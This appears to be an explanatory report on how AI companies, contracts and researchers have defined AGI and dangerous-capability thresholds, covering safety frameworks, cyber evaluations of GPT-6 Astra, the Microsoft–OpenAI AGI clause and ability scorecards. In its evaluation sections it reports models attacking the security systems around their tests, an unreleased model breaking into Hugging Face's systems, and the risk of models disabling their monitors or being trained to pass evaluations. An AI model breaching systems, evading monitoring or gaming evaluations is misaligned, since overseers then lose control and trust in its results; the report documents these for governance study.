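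1. **The harm.** Terrorists use a known type of biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. **The ability.** A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic relevant training, enabling them to create such a weapon. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
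3. **The test.** Automated tests measure whether the model supplies useful information and can operate relevant tools. A score chosen in advance signals that it may have reached the threshold, and experts can follow up with slower studies.
4. **The margin.** Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available supporting software, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It starts preparing safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold.
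5. **The safeguards.** Before release, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and misuse, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and limiting who has access.

The fixed date in the second step keeps the threshold from moving as AI tools become common. Without a fixed date, each new model might seem to add only a little risk over the previous one, even if the total increase was large.

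Testing is the weakest part of this approach, since nobody can ethically ask a novice to make a biological weapon. A model might score well by recalling facts that make little practical difference. A capable model might also score badly because testers have not found the right way to use it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

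A test score alone does not determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. Such a threshold is more specific than "most economically valuable work", but somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help.

### Three company frameworks

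Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third leading AI company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such policies. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

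| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main levels | AI Safety Levels, now in an appendix | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels added in some areas |
| Main requirements | Risk reports, a safety roadmap and procedures for outside review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safety and security measures, applied before a model reaches a critical level |
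| Where AGI appears | In none of the section headings | In the company's mission statement, at the start | In the announcement of the previous version |

Anthropic has changed its approach most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy matched capability levels with required protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. The version released in February 2026 no longer contained this promise in its original form. The policy now begins with industry-wide recommendations, which are separate from the company's own roadmap and risk reports.

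OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that do not yet meet these conditions, such as acting alone for long periods, go on a separate list for further research.

Google DeepMind's framework covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of its most advanced models. When the company announced the previous version in September 2025, three senior staff members wrote about staying ahead of risks "as capabilities advance toward artificial general intelligence" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

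These companies therefore use AGI to describe where they think they are going, but their thresholds do not depend on it. METR's comparison includes even Magic, which called its framework an "AGI Readiness Policy", because Magic also sets thresholds for specific capabilities.

### When developers treated thresholds as met

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, the first time it had used that level. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model crossed the threshold.

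OpenAI did much the same two months later. It had warned in June 2025 that its upcoming models might reach the High level in biology, and in July it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution.

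Both companies used the margin sensibly, since proof might not come until an attack. But the margin makes the ratings easy to misread, because "High" in biology meant that the developer was unsure whether its model had crossed the line.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. Axios reports that scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for another OpenAI model that November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released.

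A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra qualified. The model got a perfect score on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

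*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the same two models. Success on hard tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 17 to 39 percent, but neither model solved any task in the most difficult class. Astra could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fail at some attacks.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supplied further evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes AISI's hardest simulated company network to date. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

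| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. A setup error also gave the models some extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI still judged that the results support a Critical rating for both models. The results are good evidence that the models can attack a protected target without help, but results from a single simulated network cannot show that the models would succeed against many real systems.

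OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it three months before AISI published these results. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only some training, for two weeks, after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued training on a smaller scale and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating.

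OpenAI argued that its new protections reduced the risk enough. In tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models extremely difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a determined attacker can keep trying until a request gets through. The company therefore added monitoring and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

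### General-purpose AI in European law and the Singapore Consensus

Legislators also had to decide which systems to regulate. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition requires breadth but not human-level ability, so it applied to models that already existed.

The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", including testing the models and reducing serious risks. The main criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

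A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. However, computing power is an imperfect measure of ability, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. The Act allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model does not present such risks despite exceeding the figure, and by letting the European Commission classify a model below the figure as risky or change the figure. The presumption is therefore best understood as a way of choosing which models to examine closely.

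Companies introduced these frameworks voluntarily, but the frameworks also influenced the law. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, sets out how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Researchers from different countries also settled on general-purpose AI as their subject. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), focuses on systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Its contributors came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

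They define AGI in a glossary as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and add that this implies high autonomy and the ability to do most economically valuable remote work. But they don't claim that their definitions are better than others, and they set the scope of the research by general-purpose AI rather than AGI. This let people cooperate without first agreeing on what AGI means.

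Song and colleagues also suggest that competing companies could work together on risk thresholds, just as Boeing and Airbus share information about aircraft safety. A company gains little by keeping such thresholds secret, and a serious accident at one company could harm the others too.

### More testing, and what it can miss

A company that promises to act at a threshold needs someone to measure whether a model has reached it. The frameworks therefore gave developers a reason to pay for tests and admit outside testers. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological capabilities, but it found that an early version with some outer protections switched off rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported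 this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

That is a practical benefit of testing, but a perfect score on the same test cannot show whether OpenAI had fixed the general problem or only the model's responses to the requests SecureBio tried. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that developers might train models to pass evaluations without making them safer, and compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They also warned that a badly managed test could itself cause harm. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

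Tests also go out of date quickly. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models succeeded the first time AISI tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

A more basic problem is that some harms do not come from any one ability. Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks, such as a gradual handover of political decisions to AI systems, because these depend heavily on conditions outside the model, so testing the model reveals less about them. This limit is reasonable, but it becomes a problem if companies treat the tests as a complete account of the danger, which the paper explicitly advised against.

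OpenAI's criteria make the omission more likely. A harm that builds up slowly may be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy, and one that nobody knows how to measure cannot have a threshold. Persuasion is an example of how the criteria affect what the framework covers. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

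The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society had to respond to many of the problems, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking them. He pointed out that the framework's previous version had defined a Critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such an ability could surely contribute to severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its framework. Companies can therefore disagree about which abilities to track even when they use the same general method.

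Dangerous abilities may also matter most in combination. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring extra safeguards against misalignment if a model that can act alone for long periods also reaches the High level in cybersecurity. Such a model might be able to disable the systems that monitor it. But a developer can only write rules for combinations it has thought of.

### Who can change a threshold

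The companies that have to obey these thresholds also write them. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions could prevent the worst kind of race, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

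A rule may also change just as it starts to matter. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The companies reply that early rules would inevitably need correction. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy, it said that more than two years of experience had shown benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The companies' argument is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests would be informative. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of critical levels, and in April 2026 it added levels for tracking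 capabilities in some areas.

Critics mostly accept that the frameworks have improved, but doubt that they bind the companies that wrote them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls that version clearer than the old one but too vague about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that framework, approves of the new capability levels and stronger security, but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Legal requirements only partly solve this problem. California's law, for example, defines catastrophic risk, but OpenAI still writes its own procedures for assessing and reducing it.

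## AGI as a contract term, 2019–2026

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, made some of Microsoft's rights, and later some payments, depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. People call these terms the AGI clause. OpenAI can revise the thresholds in its safety framework by itself, but it shared this one with Microsoft. The companies renegotiated the terms several times and published only parts of them, so the record combines company statements, court exhibits and press reports.

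| Version | How it became public | Who decides | Test for AGI | Effect on Microsoft | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Company statements, then a court exhibit | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Can license earlier technology but has no rights to AGI | Gets $1 billion and keeps AGI |
| 2023 | Press reports | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Keeps its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full | Gets $10 billion but finds it harder to end Microsoft's rights |
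| October 2025 | Company statement | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Not published | Keeps models and products until 2032, but AGI ends its exclusive rights and its share of revenue | Can restructure, but cannot end Microsoft's rights alone |
| February 2026 | Joint statement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Company statement | Nobody, for payments | None, for payments | Gets payments until 2030, up to a cap, and a non-exclusive licence until 2032 | Can sell through any cloud company, but pays even if it reaches AGI |

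### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI's research needed a lot of money for computing power, but that building a product to raise it would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

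Brockman's announcement describes an AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract contained a different definition, which became public only in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement uses almost the same definition as OpenAI's charter. A machine that did most paid work better than the people now doing it, without being a world expert in anything, would therefore be an AGI under the contract but not under the announcement.

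The contract also uses "a system" where the charter uses "systems", so lawyers could have argued over whether hundreds of specialised programs counted as one system. The definition left so much open that it mattered who would apply it. In November 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's website, which gave the decision to the six directors of its non-profit board. If they decided that OpenAI had "attained AGI", the system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

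Microsoft may have accepted this limit because AGI seemed remote and the company thought it was giving up little. GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that the head of Microsoft's AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the company to make money mainly from OpenAI's spending on Azure, its cloud computing service.

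### Defining AGI by profit

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test for AGI in 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

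The profit test is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's website, which in November 2023 still gave the charter's definition of AGI and let the board decide when it had been reached. Wired's explanation, published in June 2025, was that the profit test was a second standard, called "sufficient AGI", which the 2023 agreement had added while leaving the board's power in place, and that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have met it.

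Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do because it also depends on costs, prices and competitors. Suppose a system is worth $50 billion a year to its customers and costs $20 billion a year to run. If OpenAI is the only seller, it could charge almost the full $50 billion, earn nearly $30 billion a year and pass $100 billion in total profit in about three and a half years. If a rival offers an equally good system, competition might push the price down to $21 billion. OpenAI would then earn $1 billion a year from the same machine and need a century to reach the same total.

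A company can also make this much money without anything resembling general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising.

The reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn them first. This brings the test slightly closer to measuring the system itself, but someone would have to forecast the profits. The forecast would depend on assumptions about price, the number of years and competitors' responses, and the two companies would have had opposite incentives in choosing them.

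Microsoft and OpenAI might still have preferred the profit test. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, with any further profit going to the non-profit. A threshold equal to the cap therefore worked rather like a loan agreement, with Microsoft keeping its special rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due. It also protected Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from being cut off if the board declared AGI early. Lawyers and accountants also have far more experience arguing about profits than about whether a machine is "highly autonomous".

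OpenAI gave up some of its bargaining power for money. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the cap was so high that OpenAI was far from meeting the profit test. Hood had written in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded from the 2024 report that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

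### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company, and Microsoft's approval rights covered such a change. The two companies signed a new agreement in October. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Verification would have several effects:

- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would no longer be the only cloud service offering direct access to OpenAI's models.
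- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The last of these reversed the original idea, which was that Microsoft would have no rights to an AGI at all.

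Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies didn't publish the limits but described them as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so the limits would not have restricted Microsoft at the time.

The panel protected Microsoft better than it protected the public. OpenAI would save money by declaring AGI, which gave it a reason to declare too early, and the panel could refuse to confirm the claim. But the published terms gave the panel a role only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built an AGI and kept quiet about it, the panel apparently could not have raised the matter.

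TechRadar observed that nobody outside the companies knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would decide. Altman said in a livestream at the time that setting the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI would at least have to satisfy Microsoft.

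On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own agreement still applied. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026), but they did not give the definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would judge AGI by work, profits or something else.

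### Fixed dates instead of AGI

Two months later, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud company.

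The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reach the same conclusion. This is probably right, since the main rights and payments now end on fixed dates, but a small part of the clause may survive. In October the companies had agreed that Microsoft's access to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and the April announcement covers only models and products.

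The reasons for the change appear to have been commercial. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Associated Press's *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the new terms would help it do so. Microsoft was starting to rely on other suppliers such as Anthropic. Investors can value payments that end in 2030 much more easily than payments that end when a panel agrees that AGI exists. Because of the change, Brockman's remarks about the arrival of AGI in September 2026 also did not put those payments in doubt.

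### The unpublished paper on five levels

The best evidence that the clause affected research is a June 2025 Wired report about an internal paper that OpenAI never released. "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" was reportedly nearly finished in late 2024. According to Wired's unnamed sources, it set out a scale for classifying AI systems, and OpenAI held it back partly because of the partnership with Microsoft. Specific statements about levels of ability might have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later.

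A lawyer might worry that if OpenAI published a scale and placed its best models near the bottom, Microsoft could quote the paper against any claim of AGI in the next year or two. Without a published scale, OpenAI would have more freedom to choose when to make that claim.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Wired that the levels were an early attempt at classification, and that it would be inaccurate to say the company had held back the ideas to protect the partnership. Fortune (2024) had already discussed the basic scale that July, including a level for AI that helps to make inventions and one for AI that does the work of a whole organisation. So withholding the paper could have hidden OpenAI's detailed criteria and its ratings of its own models, but not the existence of the scale.

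Wired's account is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and OpenAI denies the central point. If it is accurate, the clause discouraged OpenAI from publishing a clearer account of what AGI meant, even though its contract depended on the term. That work concerned how to classify AI systems, which bears on safety only indirectly. There is no similar report of the clause changing what OpenAI's researchers studied about misuse or misalignment.

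### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, tried to have a court apply the clause. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in February 2024, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He requested the same ruling on Q*, a system OpenAI was reportedly developing. If he had won on this point, Microsoft might have lost the right to use a model it had already built into its office software.

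In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) relied partly on exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and had scored 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who wrote in their "Sparks" paper that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of an AGI.

This evidence did not meet the contract's definition. A lawyer's job involves much more than passing the bar exam, and GPT-4 was not highly autonomous, because it needed a person to direct nearly everything it did. Musk claimed that it beat humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", a much weaker claim than that it beat them at most economically valuable work. The researchers he quoted had also called GPT-4 an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI. Musk could not have considered the reported profit test,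 which became public ten months later. GPT-4 was even less likely to meet that test.

Musk had a better argument about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Altman returned after his dismissal in November 2023, most of OpenAI's directors had to leave. Musk argued that Altman and Microsoft had chosen their replacements. He wrote that AGI would "always be a day away", because the new directors would have every reason to put off a finding that would end Microsoft's licence.

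Court exhibits published later give this some support. GeekWire describes text messages in which Altman discussed possible directors with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Nadella rejected one candidate, and Scott's verdict on another was "Strong strong no". Microsoft had no seat on the board at the time. The messages show that Microsoft had influence over who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but not that the new directors would have judged dishonestly.

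OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a court filing, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment among Musk's claims.

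After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Because the verdict concerned only timing, it leaves open whether GPT-4 was an AGI and how a judge would interpret "most economically valuable work".

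### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026, another deal was reported in which reaching AGI could release money. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relays a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and a further $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or went public. The terms were still under negotiation, and Reuters could not verify the report.

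The final agreement confirms part of this. According to GeekWire, Amazon's filings with the US financial regulator show that it may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but must buy them if there is a public sale of shares or a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon would have five business days to buy the shares after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the definition of that event is withheld from the filing. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028.

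Some journalists speculated that the hidden event might be AGI. GeekWire thought a comment Altman made to CNBC suggested otherwise: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But a deal in which AGI triggers a payment does not stop when OpenAI reaches AGI, so his comment does not rule out the reported condition.

Such a condition would have given OpenAI a strong reason to announce AGI early, particularly if its plans for a public share sale fell through. Under the 2019 terms, an announcement would mainly have taken something away from Microsoft, the investor. Both arrangements give the companies involved a financial interest in whether the test for AGI is met, so safety researchers have little to gain from either unless somebody independent applies it.

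### Whether the clause made AGI safer

Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI's founders were worried about who would control AGI. In a September 2017 email described by The Verge, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wanted to avoid what they called an AGI dictatorship. The 2019 clause applied a similar principle to an investor, since Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's earlier inventions but would have no claim on AGI.

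As first written, the clause could have been a useful safeguard. Most of OpenAI's directors had no financial stake in the company, according to Musk's complaint. If they had believed a new system was AGI, they could have kept it out of Microsoft's products and taken time to decide how to use it. Microsoft would have had no contractual right to object, even with billions of dollars at stake.

The clause limited only what Microsoft could do with an AGI, so OpenAI remained free to sell the system or release it without enough testing. The clause's test for AGI was also unrelated to danger, so a model that was dangerously good at hacking but poor at most jobs would have gone to Microsoft under the ordinary licence. The reported profit test made this problem worse, because a system could become dangerous long before anyone could expect it to earn $100 billion.

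OpenAI never announced that it had reached AGI under any of these agreements, so nobody knows whether its board would have enforced the limit and cut Microsoft off from AGI. Doing so would have meant challenging the company the board most depended on. The board's position was weak in 2023, when Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered to hire its staff. Microsoft had also obtained a veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure as early as 2019.

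The clause had lost most of its value as a safeguard before April 2026. It stopped keeping AGI from Microsoft in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI, and the published terms do not explain the required "safety guardrails". The April amendment mainly settled dates and payments. It also ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, which may have made it less likely that a single outside company would control access to OpenAI's technology, though the founders did not intend for several companies to compete to sell the same powerful system either.

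OpenAI's own system of control remains, and it does not depend on a finding that AGI has been achieved. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees safety across the whole organisation. Paul Christiano, who worked on learning from human feedback, is one of the Foundation's directors.

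These arrangements have an advantage over the clause because they can apply to a dangerous model whether or not anyone calls it an AGI. But they rely on directors who have to consider the company's commercial success. The cap on investors' returns is gone, and the Foundation held about $130 billion of the company's shares when the new structure took effect. Apart from Kolter, all the Foundation's directors at that time were also due to sit on the board of the company they oversee.

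## Ability scorecards and the claim that AGI has arrived, 2025–2026

By April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying payments to AGI, researchers had two detailed ways of scoring general intelligence. One compares a machine's abilities with a person's, and the other measures how efficiently a machine learns something new. OpenAI's president used neither when he said in September 2026 that the "AGI era" had begun.

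### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in October 2025. To make "a well-educated adult" a testable standard, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from patterns in more than a century of test results. For example, people who do well on one test of short-term recall tend to do well on others, which suggests that these tests measure a common ability.

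Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
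| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and using information briefly | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
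| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate it would reach 100 around the start of 2029, but that forecast would be unreliable, because the whole rise came from seven of the abilities and long-term memory storage had not improved. Tests of this ability include remembering the gist of a story, recalling an event and its context, and applying a user's corrections consistently without a reminder.

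A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90 out of 100. It might write an excellent report on Monday and on Tuesday not remember who the client was or what changes they had asked for. If the overall score were the lowest of the ten results instead of their sum, this system would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it an AGI, since it falls short of 100, but people who see only the total could easily think it is nearly one and misjudge what is missing. They also chose equal weights to reward breadth, not because the theory implies that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning.

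Whether a machine needs this kind of memory is debatable, because developers can let a model write notes to a file and read them later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treated the choice between notes and changes to the model itself as a technical detail. He cared more about whether the system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt, and he thought notes had already taken the technology remarkably far. Hendrycks and colleagues might disagree, because they wanted to test underlying abilities and avoid tasks that a system could do by compensating for an ability it lacks.

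Google DeepMind researchers proposed a similar method in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also has ten headings, including several that the earlier list lacks, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. The method has three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks that it has not seen before, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results.
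2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each of the ten abilities, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is ten percentages instead of a single total, which makes a lack of memory much harder to overlook. A system that beats half the sample on every ability should do well in many real situations, while one that beats less than half on any ability will probably struggle in some. The researchers would want further evidence even about a system that beat 99 percent of people on all ten, since no sample includes the full range of human ability.

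They were cautious and scored no actual systems, illustrating their method with invented ones instead. They thought that there were too few tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that too many of the good tests were public, so models might have seen the answers in training. Hendrycks and colleagues produced scores sooner by letting anyone assess a system by hand with the best tests available.

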